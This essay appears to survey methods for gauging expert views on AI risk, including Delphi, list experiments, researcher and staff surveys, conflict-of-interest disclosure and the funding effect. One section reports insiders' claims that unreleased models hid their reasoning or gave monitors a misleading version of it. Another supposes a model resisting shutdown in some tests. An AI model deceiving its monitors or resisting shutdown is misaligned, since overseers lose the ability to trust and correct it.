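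*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured group methods. They also warned that laboratory versions often differed from the original method, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received.

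This is fairly good evidence for Delphi but weaker evidence for anonymity. People whose separate answers are averaged have no audience to fear either, so Delphi's advantage over averaging must come mainly from the feedback and the chance to revise. Its advantage over ordinary discussion could come from anonymity, from the structure or from both. The experiments also mostly used questions that didn't affect anyone's salary. An AI company's staff have more reason to hide their views, so anonymity might matter more to them, but the review can't show that it does.

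### List experiments

Researchers can estimate how many people hold a view without asking any of them to admit to it. Suppose an organiser wants to know how many of a developer's staff think its next model is too dangerous to release. She randomly assigns 400 employees to two equal groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and each person says how many are true of them but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I think our next model is too dangerous to release".

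If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.2, the extra statement accounts for the difference:

2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3.

About 30% of the staff therefore hold the view, and usually nobody can tell who they are. But an employee who answers "five" has admitted to everything on the list, so the organiser should choose harmless statements that are unlikely all to be true of the same person.

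This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the true share could easily lie between 10% and 50%. Asking all 400 people directly would give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, provided they answered honestly. The list experiment would need about 19 times as many people to match that, more than most AI companies could supply.

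List experiments are worth using only where fear badly distorts direct answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined the results of existing list experiments and found that the distortion was typically under ten percentage points. Most of those experiments concerned topics such as prejudice and voting. An employee with valuable shares may have stronger reasons to conceal her opinion, but in a company of 400 people a list experiment could fail to detect even a distortion of 15 points.

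### Officials who learned that the public would read their words

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) uses a natural experiment at the US Federal Reserve to study what happens when people lose confidentiality. Members of the committee that sets American interest rates used to believe that staff erased the recordings of their meetings after writing the minutes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon committed to publishing them after about five years.

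They used software to sort members' remarks by topic, and compared meetings before and after the change. They looked especially at how much newcomers changed compared with veterans, because newcomers still had reputations to make. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers began to cover more topics and cite more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. In the debate over interest rates, they interrupted less, asked fewer questions and spoke more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

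Hansen, McMahon and Prat also measured a member's influence by how much colleagues later talked about the same topics. On this measure the newcomers became more influential, which suggests that their better preparation outweighed their added conformity. The study did not test whether the committee made better decisions on interest rates.

A developer's safety committee would probably face a similar trade-off. Private meetings would make junior staff more willing to disagree with an executive, but those staff might read the test results less carefully beforehand. The company could encourage some openness and some care by asking for written assessments before the meeting and hiding the writers' names from everyone except an outside reviewer, who would later judge the quality of the assessments. The later review would also fit the forecasting experiment by Chang and colleagues, in which people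 forecast better when they had to answer for their accuracy.

### What AI researchers say

In the late-2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to Alexander. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

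Critics of the Grace surveys suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds using the 2023 survey, which used very similar methods. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 15% took part. Half of those asked about extinction or disempowerment put the chance at 5% or more. If nothing were known about the non-respondents, the share of all 20,000 who would say the same could be anywhere from 7.5% (0.15 × 0.5) to 92.5%.

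The organisers have good reasons to think that the true share is far from either extreme. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They paid respondents, which attracts people who don't care about the subject, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little or not at all about the matter, so committed campaigners can't account for the result.

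Because the organisers knew whom they had invited, they could also compare respondents with people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of the danger. Neither difference is large enough to change the overall results much. The organisers could not have made these checks with a strictly anonymous survey posted on a website.

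The survey therefore seems a reasonable guide to what AI researchers think, but the researchers can be badly wrong. Todd notes that in 2024 their median estimate for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or something similar was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, and an Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased version of Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

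A median date is the year by which a typical respondent thought success was as likely as not, so many respondents would have allowed some chance of it happening sooner. Even so, 28 years is a very large error. Fear probably does not explain it, since few academics would have risked anything by saying that AI would soon be good at mathematics. They mostly seem to have given sincere forecasts that were wrong.

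Respondents' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that rewording a question while keeping the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimated date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier. Someone who has thought about a question for a minute may answer sincerely without having a settled belief.

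Anonymous answers also prevent readers from learning whom to trust. Some of the 1,580 researchers presumably expected the mathematical breakthrough much sooner than the rest, and it would be useful to know how worried those people are about extinction. The organisers could check this in the existing data for anyone who answered both questions. To build a record over several years, they could give each researcher a permanent pseudonym and publish scores under it, just as forecasting tournaments publish scores for named forecasters.

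### Surveys of people who are already worried

Selection is a much bigger problem in surveys of people at an event about AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the lowest answer was 5%. None of them came close to the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who had put existential catastrophe, defined more narrowly, at 0.12%.

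The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One did not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

A commenter on the published results complained of an echo chamber. He said the organisers chose people partly because they shared certain ideas, gave them memos by central figures in the same circle, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about who was invited. The survey is useful for learning what this group thinks and how much its members disagree, with nine of the 59 answering 70% or above.

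The audience at a public debate can be even less typical. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median AI researcher gave 5% on a similar question in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced a good deal since then, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

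### What company staff say in private

Employees of frontier developers have more to lose than academics, and they see models that no outsider has tested. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. According to these sources, the models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

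Much of this alarm is public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The sources needed anonymity more for their comments about their bosses. They feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

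The Axios report is good evidence that some employees at both companies are seriously worried, and the claims about particular tests are specific enough for an outside evaluator to check. But the report can't show how common the worry is. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and contented employees have little reason to call a reporter. Some sources may also have wanted to influence an internal argument over whether to release a model.

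A public statement gives larger numbers but has a different bias. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement now has 1,171 signatories. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed under their own names. With such leaders on the list, signing might even have helped some people's careers. Nobody could sign to disagree, so the list doesn't show how many employees read the statement and rejected it.

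### Is there a survey of staff with a known sample?

No published survey of frontier developers' staff appears to have combined confidentiality with a known sample. The nearest examples covered other groups or mixed company staff with outsiders. GovAI's *New Survey* reports responses from 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society. Thirty-three of the respondents agreed to be listed as participants. The questions covered what companies should do, such as which safety practices to adopt, not how dangerous respondents thought their own employers' models were. An older survey, described in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, went to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, including some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, and the organiser published their answers without names.

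The nonprofit AIWI has opened an anonymous survey to all employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle concerns they receive. AIWI says it won't rank the companies, which gives respondents less reason to make their employer look good.

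AIWI doesn't ask for names, and respondents don't have to say where they work. To keep out impostors, it plans to ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer and to look for contradictory responses. It also plans to monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to collect no metadata. A former employee could pass the trivia test, and a cautious current employee might notice the conflict over metadata and abandon the survey. Even if every respondent is genuine, AIWI can't calculate a response rate, because its respondents chose to click on a link.

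An outside body could do better by drawing a random sample from a company's staff list and sending each person a single-use code for the survey. It would store the names separately from the answers and publish how many people it had invited. The company would have to hand over the list, and employees would have to believe that nobody would match the codes to the names. Suppose 300 of the 500 people invited replied, and 120 of them said the company's next model was too dangerous to release. Then at least 24% of the sample would hold that view, even if everyone who didn't reply disagreed.

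## Disclosure of financial and personal interests

In a disclosure, a named person tells readers what she stands to gain or lose, for example that she owns shares in the company whose model she is assessing. Anonymous surveys take the opposite approach and protect people by hiding who is speaking. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a medical guidance document, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement, so a person can declare one without admitting that she is biased.

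### Why discounting is hard

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two ways disclosure might help. Readers can discount what an adviser with a conflict of interest tells them, or advisers can avoid such conflicts because they know readers will see them.

To correct for a bias, readers need to know its direction and size. Suppose an employee's shares have lowered her stated probability of catastrophe from 6% to 4%. A reader who adds two points recovers the estimate she would otherwise have given. A reader who adds six points arrives at 10%, which is four points too high and twice as far off as if he had ignored the disclosure. If the bias is b and the reader corrects by d in the right direction, the remaining error is |b − d|, which is smaller than b only when d is less than 2b. A correction in the wrong direction always increases the error.

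Readers who learn that someone owns shares in an AI company still don't know how much the shares bias her views, or in which direction. Most readers would guess that shares make people play down the danger, but some critics think that alarm raises the value of AI companies. People also tend to imagine bias as deliberate corruption, so they underestimate how much it affects someone who seems honest. For example, many patients accept that gifts influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that gifts influence their own doctor.

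Even a blunt warning may have no effect. In an experiment by Daylian Cain and Don Moore, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

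Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Cain, Moore and George Loewenstein showed this in 2005 in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain describes the experiment in full in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and read an adviser's suggestion.

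Estimators always earned more for accuracy, as did one group of advisers. The other advisers earned more when estimators guessed too high, and half of their suggestions came with a note disclosing that incentive.

| Average | Advisers paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
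| Excess over adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators discounted the suggestions by roughly $2.50 more, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Oddly, the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, because the jars held $18.16 on average and the students tended to undervalue them. Individual estimates were further out, though, and a student who sensibly marked down an inflated suggestion could end up further from the truth.

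A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when they kept their incentive hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in handwriting. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the people estimating the prices again earned less after disclosure. Later research has supported the effect on advisers better than the effect on the people they advise.

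Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount what they say. They may also feel that disclosure entitles them to push their own interests. In a follow-up study, people thought it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. An AI company's employee who begins an essay by disclosing her shares in the company might likewise feel free to argue its case, without noticing that she has become less careful.

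### Pressure to go along

People who distrust an adviser after a disclosure may still follow the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people chose between two lotteries after receiving a stranger's recommendation. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred the first lottery, but advisers with a conflict of interest won a prize only if the chooser picked the second. 42% of choosers picked the second lottery when advisers hid this incentive, and 76% did when advisers disclosed it.

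The choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable refusing. With larger prizes, the share who took the worse lottery rose from 30% to 75%. In another experiment, 75% took it when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when they learned of it privately from the organisers' instructions. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people also comply because they worry that refusing advice will look like an accusation of bias.

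Someone reading a paper at home feels little of this pressure, but a minister in a face-to-face briefing with a developer's chief scientist may feel a lot of it, as may a junior employee on a safety committee. For such meetings, it would be better if an official circulated a list of everyone's interests beforehand and the committee decided later, in private. In the lottery experiments, choosers were less likely to follow bad advice when they had time to reconsider or could choose unobserved.

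Disclosure can even make advice more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, although the effect weakened when they thought carefully about the disclosure. The risk seems especially high in AI, where a job at a frontier developer is both a conflict of interest and a source of knowledge.

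### What doctors and reviewers do with disclosures

Professional readers sometimes heavily discount research when they learn that industry funded it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that differed in the quality of their methods and their source of funding. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that the physicians recognised differences in quality, but at the same level of quality they found industry-funded trials less credible than trials with government funding or no named funder. According to NEJM Clinician, they were also less willing to prescribe drugs tested in the industry-funded trials.

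This lower trust might be reasonable, since a company can withhold data or leave trials with bad results unpublished, and someone reading a single summary can't tell whether it has. There is also evidence that sponsorship can affect research findings. But the physicians couldn't tell from the summaries how much less to trust a trial, so their trust in a strong one could fall by the right amount or by far too much.

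Other doctors paid less attention to funding. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding didn't change how they rated a trial, even though many were wary of drug companies. Psychiatrists who saw company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than the others did. If the same pattern holds in AI, readers with ties to developers may be the least inclined to discount a developer's research. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

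*Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic test, a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. Randomly chosen reviewers saw the authors' disclosures, and the rest did not. On a five-point scale, reviewers rated manuscripts 2.74 on average with the disclosures and 2.70 without them. When authors had declared a conflict, the average rating was 2.96 from reviewers who knew about it and 2.85 from those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

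The reviewers said that conflicts of interest mattered and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that they had no clear guidance on how to do so. John and colleagues think that earlier experiments exaggerated the effect of disclosure, because a doctor who compares several invented summaries can guess what the researchers are testing. Their own result deserves more weight for that reason. It shows that sending reviewers a disclosure statement is not enough to make them lower their ratings, though the reviewers may have been right not to, since some of the conflicted papers may have been sound.

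### When disclosure improves conduct

Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help other people guess how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in. The advisers knew the answer, but the people they advised saw only nine dots. In the first experiment, advisers could not refuse the conflict and earned more if the guess was too high. Their advice was on average 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 dots too high with it.

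In the second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. When they didn't have to disclose a conflict of interest, 63% accepted it, but only 33% did when disclosure was required. With disclosure, the advice was much less biased on average, and the share of people who guessed within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

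A third experiment added a group of advisers who could choose whether to disclose. About 23% of them accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 39% when there was no disclosure. All the advisers in this group who refused the conflict chose to disclose that they had none. But the experimenters always told people when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, whereas readers of an ordinary report may not notice a missing disclosure statement.

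Professional norms may also affect how advisers respond to disclosure. Sunita Sah told Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet that practising physicians and financial advisers gave better advice when they had to disclose their interests, unlike the volunteers who had played advisers. She thinks disclosure reminded the professionals of what their profession expected. AI forecasting and policy advice have no equally settled professional code, so it is unclear whether AI experts would respond more like the professionals or the volunteers.

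Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with results favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The advisers in the dot experiments also knew the right answer, whereas nobody knows the right probability of an AI catastrophe.

In AI, disclosure still seems more likely to help where people can refuse the money. An academic can decline a consulting contract, and a think tank can decline a grant, if declaring it would be embarrassing enough. An AI developer's employee usually can't give up her salary without leaving, so disclosure is less likely to change her behaviour. It might persuade some staff to ask for cash instead of shares, if their employer allows it.

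### Rules for AI research

Machine-learning conferences already collect some of this information. NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to declare the funding for a paper and any competing interests, which it defines as related financial activities outside the work. Because reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, the statement appears only in the final version, so it informs readers but not reviewers. Much of the writing on AI risk never goes through a conference or journal, since companies and researchers publish it as reports, preprints or blog posts.

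The general science journals *Science* and *Nature* require authors to disclose non-financial interests as well as financial ones. *Science* counts political, religious or ideological beliefs as non-financial interests if they might interfere with an unbiased publication process.

Authors don't always disclose their interests. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined research on bowel disease and found that, of 116 authors with relevant financial ties, 77% disclosed them fully and 13% disclosed none. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found that 13 of 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks had authors with undisclosed conflicts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for AI research. It would be harder to measure, because American law requires drug and device companies to report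 their payments to physicians in a public database but has no equivalent requirement for AI companies' payments to academics.

### The philosophers' letter

In July 2026 the philosophers Craig Callender and Cailin O'Connor published an open letter about conflicts of interest in philosophy, where AI companies increasingly pay for research, fellowships and consulting. Their central demand, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), is that every philosophy journal require authors to disclose any potential conflict that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. The financial interests they list include employment, consultancy, grants and investments. The non-financial ones include current and former affiliations, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees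 of relevant companies.

In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender base their case on the history of tobacco. A company can pay for true results that draw attention elsewhere rather than buy false ones, as when a drinks company funds research on exercise instead of sugar. They call disclosure an easy first step, and about 170 people had signed by the time they wrote.

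The critical essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that funding matters even if, as philosophers might reply, anyone can check an argument, because a reader can't see which questions an author decided not to ask or which objections she passed over. The essay's author, who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, supports the core proposal but thinks the letter goes too far in places.

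One complaint in the essay is that "personal relationships" is too broad a category. A commenter on O'Connor and Callender's post suggested that journals collect this information without publishing it by default. That seems a sensible compromise. If an author's husband holds shares in a developer, her household has much the same stake as if she held them herself, but readers don't need his name.

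The essay also objects to retroactive disclosures because authors would have to meet a standard that didn't exist when they submitted their papers. It argues that a missing disclosure may call for a correction rather than a retraction. Journals could address much of the objection to retroactive disclosures by inviting authors to add a dated note to old papers and treating the note as new information, without suggesting misconduct.

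The hardest question is why the letter concentrates on industry, although it does say that authors should disclose all external funding. The essay argues that the Mellon Foundation, which has prioritised social justice in its grants since 2020, influences the humanities far more than Google does. It adds that philosophers have career reasons to criticise AI, since journals are more likely to publish criticism of it than praise. O'Connor answered a similar objection by arguing that corporate influence differs from ordinary political or religious commitments because companies often enter academic research to protect a dangerous product. The philosopher Patrick Lin responded that churches and political parties can also steer research away from dangers they would rather ignore.

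Lin has the stronger argument here, at least on AI risk. A foundation that funds safety research because it believes AI may kill everyone has no product to protect, but its grantees still have a reason to keep finding danger. O'Connor and Callender themselves name Open Philanthropy among the organizations that funded philosophy before the discipline had suitable rules.

Critics also worry that disclosure requirements might lead to stricter measures, since the letter invites journals to consider going further. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were advocating transparency, not a boycott, although he thinks refusing money is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also mentioned intermediate measures, such as a special review before a university accepts a gift.

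### What to disclose about AI risk

A useful statement would show roughly how large an interest is and which way it might bias the person who holds it, as in the following table.

| Interest | What to disclose | Likely effect on stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The company, the rough value compared with yearly income, when the holder can sell, and any promise not to criticise the company | Usually lower, but higher if alarm helps the company |
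| Employment | Jobs in the past three years, and current applications, offers or negotiations | Closer to the past or hoped-for employer's view |
| Grants | The funder, its share of the person's budget and the renewal date | Closer to the funder's known view |
| Model access | Who granted it, whether they can withdraw it, and whether they saw the text before publication | Lower, if criticism could end the access |
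| Reputation | Earlier published probabilities, books, campaigns and public bets | Closer to what the person has already said |

The list of interests to disclose should include free access to AI models, because rules that cover only money encourage people to accept other benefits instead. Cain warns that advisers may try to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. A researcher who would have to declare a $10,000 fee might prefer early access to an unreleased model, which could help her career more.

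Reputational commitments are harder to define. Lin asked whether a rule about beliefs would eventually require scholars to disclose how they vote. Limiting the requirement to relevant public statements avoids this problem and still covers anyone who has spent ten years publicly predicting an AI disaster or mocking the idea. Future employment needs a similar limit, because authors can list job applications but can't reasonably list every job they might one day want.

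Long statements could become a burden, particularly for people who travel to many sponsored conferences. Another commenter on the philosophers' post proposed a public register of interests, in which each scholar would keep an entry up to date and cite it in every paper. Readers could then see how a scholar's ties had changed, and blog posts and testimony could link to the same entry.

A register of interests could help readers choose a second opinion, though even a complete one wouldn't tell them how much to adjust a forecast. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people barely discounted conflicted advice on its own, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. They did this only if they received both pieces together, with the interests behind each disclosed, and if the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A government office that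 receives a developer's risk assessment could commission another from people with no stake in the company and read the two side by side.

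## How funding shapes research findings

Readers can better weigh a company-funded study if they know how much such funding usually changes findings. Researchers use the term "funding effect" for the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. They have measured it best in medicine, where most trial reports list their funders and many trials are similar enough to compare.

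### Drugs, devices and tobacco

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, too few to show whether those findings differed.

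The gap in tobacco research was far larger. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analysed 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with links to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75 (13%). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* called the industry-linked reviews "88 times more likely" to reach that conclusion, but 88 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is about seven.

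Some other estimates are very imprecise because their samples are small. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, three of the four reviews that sweetener companies sponsored had results favourable to sweeteners, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsors. Reviews sponsored by sweetener companies could therefore be anywhere from about two to 127 times as likely to have favourable results.

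### Sound methods and better bets

Sponsored trials did no worse than other trials on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader can't rule out a funding effect by confirming that a study was well run, because these checks don't cover why someone chose the research question or whether the sponsor ran other trials and didn't publish them.

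The ratio of 1.27 doesn't prove bias either, because sponsors may choose trials that are more likely to succeed. Suppose companies fund only trials with a 65% chance of success, while public funders fund trials with a 50% chance. Companies would then get favourable results 1.3 times as often without distorting anything.

Differences in results between funding sources often have two possible explanations. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may have influenced the trials they controlled, or they may have chosen not to share the funding of trials of their most promising products.

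Companies' choice to sponsor more promising drugs can't easily explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' conclusions did, as Lundh and colleagues found in the six papers that made the comparison. A good drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. That explanation also doesn't account for the differences between the tobacco reviews, whose authors were all judging much the same evidence, although the industry may have sought out authors who already doubted the danger.

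The clearest way to separate the explanations is to compare the same products under different sponsors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) did this with psychiatric drugs. It found that a drug appeared substantially more effective against the same rivals when its own maker paid for the trial, which would not happen if makers only backed better drugs. For example, ScienceBlog reports that 12 of the 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone found its antidepressant Effexor more effective than Prozac, compared with only one of three trials with other funding.

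Differences in dose, trial length, number of patients and severity of illness explained little of the gap. Publication bias, where trials with unwelcome results stay unpublished, was an important factor, and Oostrom suggests that preregistration may overcome it. So at least in psychiatry, sponsors' skill in choosing drugs doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Where a sponsor's money acts

A sponsor can influence research before anyone collects data by choosing which question to study. A drinks company, for example, funded research on exercise. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) also describes fossil fuel companies that sponsored work on people's carbon footprints. An AI company can likewise fund research on how criminals misuse its models while nobody studies how the models affect ordinary customers.

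The choice of comparison and measure also matters. Many experiments on social media ask people to give it up for a few weeks, which may be too short to reverse harm that built up over years. When Twitter, now X, tested whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured sharing only after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more effective than they were.

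Researchers can also set different standards of proof for benefits and harms. Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to users' well-being as significant if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10% of the time. Studies of Facebook's effect on the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with outside academics, used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The corresponding figure was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, though it would have passed the test used for well-being. The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, but in both cases the standard used favored the company's products.

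Companies can also withhold results, since their researchers usually need permission to publish. Four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company had hidden evidence of risks to children. Meta replied that it would have deleted such material only to protect minors' privacy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Google DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position. AI developers do publish some bad news, though. Anthropic, for example, has described how people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud and to develop malware.

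After researchers get their results, they still decide how to interpret them, and different descriptions can fit the same figure. If a model resists shutdown in 3% of tests, a developer's researcher may write that it nearly always complies, while a researcher at a campaign group may write that nobody can rely on it to comply.

### Bias without dishonest researchers

Money can change what a field concludes without changing anyone's mind, if it goes mainly to researchers whose methods tend to favour the funder. Suppose ten honest teams study whether a kind of AI system is harmful. Five use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and five use one that finds it 20% of the time. If each team publishes one paper, the expected share of papers finding harm is

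(5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 10 = 50%.

A company then pays for five more teams that use the second method:

(5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 15 = 40%.

No team has changed its method or misreported a result. The effect can grow, because productive teams train more students. If new researchers take up the two methods in proportion to the papers published with each, and the company again doubles the second group's output, the share falls to 32%. After another such round, it falls to about 27%.

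*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that industrial selection, in which industry funding helps some research methods spread over others, contributed to a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard under Bernard Lown counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster method, and it became the standard even among researchers without company money.

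When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had favoured the faster method before companies funded him, so he could truthfully say that their money had not changed his views.

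Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which funding never affects anyone's judgement. Twenty simulated researchers compare giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, to withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. They differ in how they measure success, so some get results that favour the drug. They share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour the drug.

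The more the company spent, the less likely the group was to settle on withholding the drug. If everyone measured success the same way, its spending had no such effect, because the company could not select researchers whose measures favored the drug. Research on AI risk looks vulnerable to the same effect, since researchers disagree about what to measure, and testing a model for an afternoon costs much less than following its users for two years.

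Adding an independent funder could make matters worse. When a public agency in the model supported the most productive researchers, it gave more money to people who were productive partly because the company funded them. The group did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

### Real results, selectively shared

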